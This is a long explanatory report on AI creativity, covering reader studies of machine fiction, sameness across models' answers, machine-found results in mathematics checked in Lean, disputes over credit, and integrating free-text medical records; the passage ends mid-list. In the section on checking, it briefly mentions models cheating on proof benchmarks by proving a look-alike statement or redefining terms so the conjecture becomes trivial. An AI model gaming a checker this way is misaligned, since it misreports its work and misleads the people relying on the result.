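Stories and poems are a more convincing test, because a reader can tell whether they are any good. Early results favored people. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite a study in which stories by language models passed the tests in a creative-writing assessment three to ten times less often than stories by professional writers. Their own study compared human writing with that of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller model called Vicuna, using two measures that don't assess quality. Human haikus and film synopses ranged over more distant meanings than the models' did, but the models' synopses scored as less repetitive.

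In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked readers instead. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programs in creative writing and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words, with no time limit. Each excerpt had to imitate one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers got 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions.

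In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to turn each description back into its passage. They left out the passages that the human writers were imitating.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 favors the machine and a ratio below 1 favors the human writer.

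| Judges and question | Odds ratio, instructions only | Odds ratio, after fine-tuning | Estimated chance of picking the fine-tuned machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |

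The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages because they divide the odds of picking the machine by the odds of picking the human. The trained writers modestly preferred the fine-tuned model's quality, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.16 to 3.02. But the same writers had strongly preferred human work when the models were given only instructions. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to report the same experiment, with 131 lay judges, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. In that paper, the experts preferred human writing 82.7% of the time before fine-tuning and AI writing 62% of the time afterwards.

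Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing clichés and other signs of machine writing. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the machine excerpts before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. Clichés accounted for some of the trained writers' dislike of detectable text.

General readers liked the machines' prose even without fine-tuning, but they barely agreed with one another about quality. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.08 for prose written before the models were fine-tuned and 0.12 for prose written after, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 among trained writers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that general readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and the inner lives of characters. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared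 human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's, though the participants were self-selected.

This is good evidence against the view that machines can't write prose that expert readers admire. It is weaker evidence about creativity. A real author had already decided what happens in each excerpt, so neither the models nor the human writers had to invent the events. Both were imitating an author, which tests whether the writing is good much more than whether it is new. The fine-tuned models had also trained on each author's complete works, while the human writers got 20 passages in their instructions, and nobody asked them to write in their own voice. The fine-tuned half of the experiment also rests on only 30 machine excerpts, one per author, however many people read them. But each model produced only one excerpt, so nobody picked the best of many.

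Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred machine writing. Many no longer trusted their ability to tell good AI writing from human writing, and they began to think that the point of writing was the process and intention behind it rather than the quality of the text. They had moved from testing the product to requiring a certain process. It's fair to be a little suspicious of a requirement that people adopt only after losing a blind comparison, but some of these writers may have believed it all along and never had a reason to say so.

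### Longer stories

A 450-word excerpt doesn't need a plot that holds together. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models could not yet balance coherence, theme and plot over thousands of words without human guidance, though the researchers thought this ability was "merely a matter of time".

No 2026 study appears to show models matching the best human writers over a long story or a novel. The available evaluations mostly compare machines with other machines. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), human readers scored 15 long stories from three AI systems. The best system, NarraWorld, averaged 84.5 out of 100, and the other two scored about 80, but the study doesn't show how a good novelist would have scored. All three systems did better at following the prompt than at style and creativity, where the automatic judge's scores matched the readers' only loosely. That mismatch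 is a reason to be careful with studies that use one language model to grade another. *POLARIS* (2026) used only two blinded human raters for longer writing, and it also compared models with each other.

*GENIE* (2026), which analyzes about 10,000 documents from 39 models, treats it as known that long machine-written stories are uncreative or homogeneous. *Fabula* (2026) reports that human writers complain of repetition, clichés, missing subtext, and predictable, preachy endings, though it notes that newer models seem to write better. Nobody has yet shown that machines match human writers at full length. The evidence is thin, because hiring experts to read novels blind is slow and expensive, and hardly anyone has done it.

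### Sameness

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found "microscope" in 70% of GPT-4's lists and "ocean" in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's. The most common word in people's lists was "car", at 1.4%. A list containing "microscope" can be excellent, but the five-hundredth such list adds very little. The main remaining objection, despite the good scores, is that a machine's answer can look original on its own and still be nearly the same answer it gives everyone else.

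Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, ran an online experiment in which some writers of short stories received ideas from a language model. These writers' stories got higher ratings for creativity, writing and enjoyment, and the less creative writers gained most. But their stories were also more alike than those of people who worked alone.

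Switching to another company's model might not add much variety. Wenger and Kenett took seven models from seven developers and measured how much their answers differed from one another, with 0 meaning identical and higher scores meaning more different. On the AUT, the models averaged 0.459 and people 0.738. The gap also appeared on the other two tests. Phrasing may explain some of it, since the gap roughly halved when the researchers counted only one-word answers (0.708 for models and 0.850 for people).

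In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary requests. They collected 26,000 open-ended queries that people had put to a chatbot and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They measured the similarity of the answers with embeddings, which are lists of numbers like GloVe's but for whole texts. Among the 25 models they report on in detail, the average similarity of one model's answers to the same query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Models from different families also shared whole phrases, as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o did when describing an iPhone case.

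Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these numbers overstate the effect. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of randomly paired answers, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point, though they acknowledge that it isn't a matched baseline. Two answers to the same question will be far more similar than that even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but considerably smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

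The same critique also shows how similar models' answers can be. When 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river, compared with 90.2% in the original researchers' data. Glaciers, calligraphers and pickpockets also appeared, often in answers that offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85.1% used a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so answers on most topics should be more varied.

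People may also favor the river metaphor, which goes back at least to Heraclitus. Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and when Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, they suspected that language models had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people, and they checked their human results against tests taken in person before chatbots were common. Their study is therefore better evidence that models' answers are more alike than people's, though it covers lists of words and uses for objects rather than metaphors or stories.

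It isn't clear that the models are converging. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. Between 2024 and 2026, models in five families became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but the differences between families grew on 14 of 21. The models did move closer together in overall meaning, and Qiu and colleagues describe them as saying "similar things in different words".

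Some of the repetition within one model comes from how researchers ask. Each request opens a new conversation, so the model has no record of its previous answers, whereas a person asked fifty times would remember theirs. A user who wants fifty different metaphors can ask for them all at once, but that doesn't help much if a million people each ask for one.

### Why models give typical answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training raises the probability of the words that came next in human text. Suppose six in ten written metaphors about time use a river. A model that learned this perfectly, and picked words in proportion to their probability, would also use a river about six times in ten, so it would be as varied as its sources. But every other model trained on the same text would learn the same proportions, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026)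 points out that many leading models probably train on overlapping collections of web pages, with similar objectives and fine-tuning methods.

Two later steps can narrow the range further. One is how a program picks words from the probabilities. Jiang and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues both used a common setting that keeps the most probable words until their probabilities add up to 90%, then discards the rest. This removes a lot of nonsense, but also some surprising words a poet might have wanted.

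The other is training on human ratings. Suppose ten people rate two opening lines. All ten give the first line 7 out of 10. Five give the second line 10, and the other five give it 2. The first line wins on average, 7 to 6, although half the raters preferred the second. A model trained to maximize the average rating learns to write the first kind of line every time, because writing the second kind even occasionally would lower its average.

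The evidence for this last step is only suggestive. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer, and found that the models developers use to predict human ratings were less accurate on answers the raters disagreed about, even when overall quality was comparable. That is consistent with the explanation about averages, but it doesn't show that ratings caused the sameness. Qiu and colleagues followed two models through successive stages of training. Later stages generally made answers more similar in meaning, but in wording and layout some differences between models grew while others shrank. Ratings probably contribute to the sameness, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

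### What reduces the sameness

The simplest remedy for repetition is more randomness. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its DAT lists less repetitive and improved its scores, but very random text stops making sense. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the cutoff for unlikely words based on the model's confidence and so allows a higher temperature. It reduced the most extreme repetition, yet 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result is weak evidence about remedies in general, since the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in diversity.

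Changing the prompt does more to vary the models' answers, though they remain more alike than people's. Wenger and Kenett told the models that they were taking a creativity test and would receive $200 for the highest score. The average distance between models' AUT answers rose from 0.459 under the standard instruction to 0.576, closing about two-fifths of the gap with people. Oddly, telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.492.

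Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the prompt on twelve topics, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers that a language model could classify, the strongest rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. By one geometric measure, the variety of the whole pool of answers more than tripled. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the researchers didn't check whether the metaphors were good. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that better prompts made individual product ideas more novel, while the models as a group kept proposing digital gadgets and other technology.

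Jiang and colleagues would also like developers to change how they train models so that users get variety without asking for it, but they didn't test such a change. Chakrabarty and colleagues' 30 fine-tuned models may be the nearest thing to a test. Readers judged the models' excerpts closer to each author's style than the trained writers' attempts. Models that write like 30 different novelists should be less alike than 30 copies of a standard chatbot, but the experiment didn't measure how much they differed.

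## Original results in mathematics and science

Mathematics is the best place to look for machine ideas that nobody has had before, because researchers can check whether an answer is right and can usually find out whether it is new. The quality of a story, by contrast, depends partly on who reads it. The statement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI could not solve problems needing novel insight became out of date for mathematics within months.

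### Propose, check, keep the best

Many machine discoveries have come from the same loop:

1. People choose a problem and write a program, the checker, that scores any proposed answer.
2. A model proposes a batch of candidates.
3. The checker scores them, and the system throws away the bad ones.
4. The model sees some of the best candidates and proposes variations on them.
5. The loop repeats until the score stops improving or the money runs out.

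Most of the proposals can be terrible, so long as the checker is reliable and cheap to run.

AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, used a version of this. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improving it by having the program play against itself, with wins and losses as the score. During a game, AlphaGo also searched ahead, trying out moves and estimating who would win. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, commentators first took its 37th move for a mistake. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's network put the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it because the search favored it, and went on to win the game.

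People had given AlphaGo the rules, the goal and a large library of human games, but not the move, which looked unlikely based on those games. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, through self-play alone, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

FunSearch, also from DeepMind, applied the loop to computer programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) used it on the cap set problem, which is easiest to picture with the card game Set. Each of the 81 cards has four features, such as color and number, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards make a set if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. At most 20 cards can lie on the table without containing a set. Mathematicians ask the same question about cards with more features.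 With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

The researchers wrote the checker and most of the program that builds the collection. A language model wrote the only missing part, the function that decides which card to try next. The checker ran each version and counted the cards, and the model then received some of the best versions and wrote another.

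*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that lets language models rewrite much larger programs. The system's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of blocks and using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. People chose the problem, wrote the scoring code, and supplied a starting program that already searched for such methods. The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known answer on about three-quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth.

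No one had found AlphaEvolve's method before, but saving one multiplication in 49 was a small improvement to an old line of work. If you apply Strassen's method repeatedly to larger matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as n^2.807, where n is the width of the matrix. With AlphaEvolve's method, it grows roughly as n^2.792. Theorists already had methods with an exponent near 2.37, though these are impractical.

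### From examples to proofs

A search like AlphaEvolve's can show that 48 multiplications are enough, but not that 47 are too few, because no example would establish that. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open problems also require a proof of a general statement, so there is no object for a program to score.

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer check a proof without a mathematician reading it. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. A language model that can write Lean can attempt any problem that can be stated in Lean and find out whether its proof is valid.

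The best-controlled test of this is FrontierMath Erdős. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogs on a website. Bloom had criticized people for treating his website as a benchmark, because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and could be solved with routine changes to known methods. For the new test, he picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting problems still open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

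Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test in which five models each got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human guidance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and Astra's total rose to five. It disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, for at most $271 each, but solved problem 1 in only two of four attempts, for $405 and $1,384. Most of the other problems got two to five attempts, all of which failed. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

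The scores may understate what Astra can do, because it had to find a proof and also write it in Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture with an 18-page argument. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the argument relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean.

By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems on Bloom's list, a quarter of them, in about three months, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release that did not follow the benchmark's rules, so the 17 can't be compared directly with Astra's two.

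### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The number of families is about 9% of the number of problems, but this isn't quite a success rate, because a family can hold several results and OpenAI itself decided which results were significant enough to publish, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes.

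Errors turned up immediately. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated both the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, a figure that Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The evidence is therefore very strong for the large minority of results with Lean proofs, but mathematicians still need months to read the rest.

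Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the code states the problem people care about and that the accompanying paper gives the same argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found a mismatch between the paper's argument and the Lean code in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but not in the way the paper describes.

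It is also unclear how much people contributed. OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Several mathematicians suggested that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because those problems were very specific or ran against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did more of the creative work than OpenAI claimed. But a model that picks its own questions can also pick ones it is able to answer, which would make the 372 families less impressive, though this objection doesn't apply to the problems Erdős posed.

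### The Riemann Hypothesis and after

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers.

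This was much more of a joint effort than OpenAI says its October results were. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* says Alpöge steered the research toward a promising approach. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta Magazine* writer who contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." His praise should be discounted somewhat because he works for the company that makes Claude, though mathematicians don't usually give away credit for such an important result.

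Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant. The determinant of a 2×2 matrix is ad − bc, and changing the minus sign to a plus gives its permanent. Computers can calculate the determinant of a huge matrix quickly, but Valiant conjectured that no similar shortcut exists for the permanent. More precisely, no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n×n matrix in a number of steps that grows only as fast as some fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports Anthropic's lower bound, which grows like exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. Since n^k equals exp(k log n), this bound eventually overtakes every fixed power of n. Both proofs come with Lean code. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic stated in its documentation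 that no human mathematician had checked its proof.

Aaronson also describes a result posted by computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, a faster method for finding the links that connect every point in a network with the lowest total weight. The problem had been open for decades. They credit the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model, "with minimal human intellectual intervention." The researchers chose to pursue the question, verified the answer and made it readable.

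### How new is new?

The cases differ a good deal in who did what:

| Result | Who chose the question | What judged the answer | New in history? | Change to the field's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | The game itself posed it | The outcome of the game | Probably, as a choice in that position | None to the rules, some to expert style |
| 512-card cap set | People | A scoring program | Yes | None |
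| 48 multiplications | People | A scoring program | Yes | None |
| Astra's Erdős results | Erdős, then Bloom | Lean | Yes | Not yet clear |
| October manuscripts | OpenAI, or partly the model | Lean for about 42% of main results | Yes, where proofs hold and nobody finds an earlier source | Not yet clear |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Riemann | Lean and other checkers | Yes | Not yet clear |

Companies have wrongly described AI results as new in history before. SiliconANGLE (2026) recalls that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had instead done a useful literature search, finding solutions in published papers that Bloom didn't know about.

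A subtler version of this happened in August 2026, when OpenAI announced ten results by Astra. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Another of the ten concerns a problem that Yuen left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he says the proof starts where his paper stopped and gets further with techniques that specialists in neighboring fields probably knew. An OpenAI proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, is mathematically sound likewise builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten guesses that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

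The theorems are still new. Human mathematicians also start from other people's papers, though they are expected to cite them. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell such a change from an important new idea.

In Boden's terms, most of these results are combinational or exploratory. The May disproof is a good example of combination. The conjecture concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and Quanta Magazine says the model used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it. Within days, people used related techniques on other important problems. Aaronson says the two proofs of Valiant's conjecture end with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book."

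The case for transformation is weaker, but there is some evidence for it. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) observes that several recent results share one framework, based on the geometry of tensors (grids of numbers with any number of dimensions). One of them is a claimed proof that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25, compared with 2.79 for AlphaEvolve's method. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* notes that the wider mathematical community has yet to review the proof. If mathematicians adopt the framework and build on it for years, machines will have changed how people do a part of mathematics, but we can't know that a few days after publication.

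Robert Marks's view that computers only interpolate within their data already looks hard to defend. In October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and released the Lean code. Almost everything a model could have read on the subject treats the hypothesis as probably true. None of this refutes the narrower limit proposed in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, that models can't form original premises from experience of the world. Epoch's checker, for instance, accepts only proofs from Lean's standard axioms, so a proof that used a new axiom would score zero, however good the axiom was.

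### Where the check takes months

Outside mathematics, there are far fewer examples, and disputes over credit are harder to resolve. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had contributed to a biological discovery (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026) reports that a research group in Copenhagen says it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, part of what looked like Claude's idea was already in its instructions. Claude may still have taken a real step beyond the group's findings, but the two accounts don't show how large a step. People had chosen what to study long before Claude saw it, and only laboratory work could test the answer.

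Mathematics has the same problem with credit, even when nobody doubts the proof, because confirming a theorem in Lean doesn't show who thought of it. According to Infobae, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had also been working on Navier–Stokes, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers in language processing each write a research idea on one of seven topics, while a language model generated ideas on the same topics. Other researchers rated the ideas without knowing who had written them, and scored the model's higher for novelty, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the humans'. But only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model produced on a topic were distinct.

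But a proposal can sound novel because no sensible researcher would try it. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. Reviewers then judged the papers blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and on many measures the human ideas ended up ahead. The model was from 2024, and a current one might do better, but a study that only rates proposals measures how good they sound, whichever model wrote them.

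Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and people who have already answered a question their own way may judge other answers harshly. Still, the agents failed even with questions chosen by people, a month before Astra's ten results in mathematics.

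### Why checking matters so much

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 independent attempts. If a program can check each attempt in minutes, that model is an excellent problem solver. But if an expert needs a week to check each attempt, checking all 300 would take her almost six years. Trying out 43 ideas in Si and colleagues' follow-up took more than 4,300 hours of skilled work.

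The checker also has to be accurate. If it wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred, those 300 attempts yield about three correct solutions and three wrong ones that look just as good. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore worked hard to stop models from cheating, for example by proving a statement that only resembles the conjecture, or by redefining a term so the conjecture becomes trivially true.

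Checking probably matters even more in training. Developers can have a model attempt vast numbers of problems and reinforce the reasoning behind answers that pass, without paying anyone to grade them. That would explain why models now write sound proofs even when no checker is running. In the second round of First Proof, a test of problems that mathematicians had solved but never published, expert referees graded ordinary written proofs without knowing who had produced them. On seven of the ten problems, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade.

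Machine successes may be less concentrated in a few fields than they appear, though. Where checking is slow, a machine's good idea can go unrecognized among hundreds of bad ones, so researchers will find successes mainly where they have the resources to check. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability to solve such problems doesn't carry over far beyond mathematics and coding, and that models could master both and still struggle to plan a wedding. One test would be to watch the sciences where robots can run experiments cheaply. If ease of checking is what matters, machines should start making discoveries there well before they do in fields where a single experiment takes a year.

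## What unstructured data is, and how machines learned to use it

The claim about unstructured data concerns humbler work than proving theorems, such as finding out from a pile of letters which medicine a patient takes. Suppose doctors treat a 67-year-old woman for an irregular heartbeat and change her blood thinner. The hospital could record her visit in any of these ways:

| Kind of data | The record |
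|---|---|
| Structured (a table row) | 40713; 2026-03-20; I48; apixaban; 5 mg; 2 |
| Semi-structured (a form) | Diagnosis: irregular heartbeat. Medication changes: off warfarin, now apixaban twice a day. Other concerns: maybe dizzy spells. |
| Unstructured (a doctor's note) | 67F, AF. Fed up w/ blood tests. Warf stopped, apix 5 bd. ?Dizzy since Xmas per daughter, pt denies. |

In the table row, a value's position fixes its meaning. The fourth entry is always a drug, so a computer can count everyone on apixaban without any information about what a drug is. The form has headings, but doctors write what they like under them. *Querying archetype-based EHRs by search ontology-based XPath engineering* points out that queries on such records can't be very precise, because nothing marks what the words under a heading mean. Someone reading the note has only the words, and must know that AF is atrial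 fibrillation (the irregular heartbeat) and "bd" means twice a day, and work out that the patient and her daughter disagree about the dizzy spells.

The row is the easiest record for a computer to use, but it leaves out the most, including details such as a family disagreement about dizziness. *Unlocking the Potential of Electronic Health Records for Health Research* explains that it is hard to predict every field a hospital will need, and that filling in so many would overburden staff. Ford, Oswald and colleagues (2020) write in *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* that British family doctors often choose one code to sum up a consultation and type notes on uncertainty and severity underneath. A new diagnosis may appear only in a hospital letter, which the practice files under a code such as "letter from specialist".

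One problem with free text is that people write it for their colleagues. *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems* gives the example of "PCI", which can mean either a procedure to open a heart artery or preventive radiation of the brain.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

People in the information business often say that 80% of data is unstructured, but no one seems to have found a measurement behind the figure. One early source is a report of November 16, 1998 by Christopher Shilakes and Julie Tylman of the investment bank Merrill Lynch. IDM's *The genesis of the EIP* credits this report with starting the hype about "enterprise information portals". Shilakes and Tylman wrote that some estimates ran as high as 80%, but it is unclear whose estimates these were. Mancini's *Deconstructing a Content Management Urban Legend* describes another search for the source, which led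 to a 1998 report by the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand. The archives of AIIM, the information-management association Mancini used to head, had no copy. He offered a free membership to anyone who could produce one, but nobody did.

Several later figures are guesses. Mancini asked 500 senior executives to estimate how much of their own organizations' data was unstructured, and their answers averaged 63%. Respondents to a survey in TDWI's *Unstructured Data* (2007) put the share at 31%, with another 22% semi-structured, though most were data professionals who rarely handled unstructured data. *What Every Executive Needs to Know About Unstructured Data?* (Muscolino, Machado and colleagues, 2023) says 90% of the data organizations generated in 2022 was unstructured. The report was sponsored by Box, which sells document storage.

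The percentage also depends on how the data is measured. A brain scan can take up more disk space than a million table rows, so a hospital's data could be almost entirely unstructured by size but mostly structured by number of records.

*Generative AI Models in Time-Varying Biomedical Data* repeats the 80% figure for health records, but Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025), in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, trace that claim to business data. They used software to pick out medical concepts from the notes of 1.8 million Dutch patients and look for a similar concept among each patient's codes. While 42% of the coded concepts had a match in the notes, only 13% of the concepts in the notes had a match among the codes, so the notes contained a great deal that the codes lacked. Visits for depression yielded about 12 concepts from the notes for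 every coded event, but visits for diabetes yielded about one.

These counts depend on the software, which can misread a note, and on how similar two concepts must be to match. But the data claim doesn't depend on an exact percentage, because a machine that could use only the codes would miss a lot of what doctors know about their patients.

### From three documents to one answer

Data integration means combining records from several sources into one consistent dataset that people can query. *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (Steiner and Bizer, 2026) divides it into matching fields, converting values to common formats, finding records that describe the same thing, and resolving conflicts. With free text, the facts have to be extracted first.

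Suppose a nurse wants to know which blood thinner Margaret Clarke is taking, and has three documents:

- a letter from her family doctor, dated March 3, 2026: "Margaret Clarke, 67, takes warfarin";
- a hospital summary from March 20: "M. Clark, born 14/02/1959. Warfarin stopped, apixaban 5 mg bd started";
- an email from a pharmacist on March 28: "Peggy Clarke (14 Feb 59) picked up her repeat warfarin today".

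A program could go through the steps like this:

1. **Extract the facts.** Each document gives a name, an age or birth date, at least one drug, and a date. The program has to attach "stopped" to warfarin and "started" to apixaban.
2. **Map them to common fields.** The two birth dates go in the same field, in the same format. The verbs are harder. "Takes", "started" and "picked up" could all go under "current drug", but prescribing a drug and collecting it are different events.
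3. **Decide which records concern the same person.** All three names are different. But Peggy is a common short form of Margaret, the birth dates agree, and someone born on that date was 67 on March 3. The three documents are probably about one woman.
4. **Resolve contradictions.** Steiner and Bizer list several common rules, including taking the majority value, the most recent value, or the value from the most trusted source. The majority rule gives warfarin, by two documents to one. The most recent document also gives warfarin. If the program trusts the hospital most, it gets apixaban.
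5. **Answer the question.**

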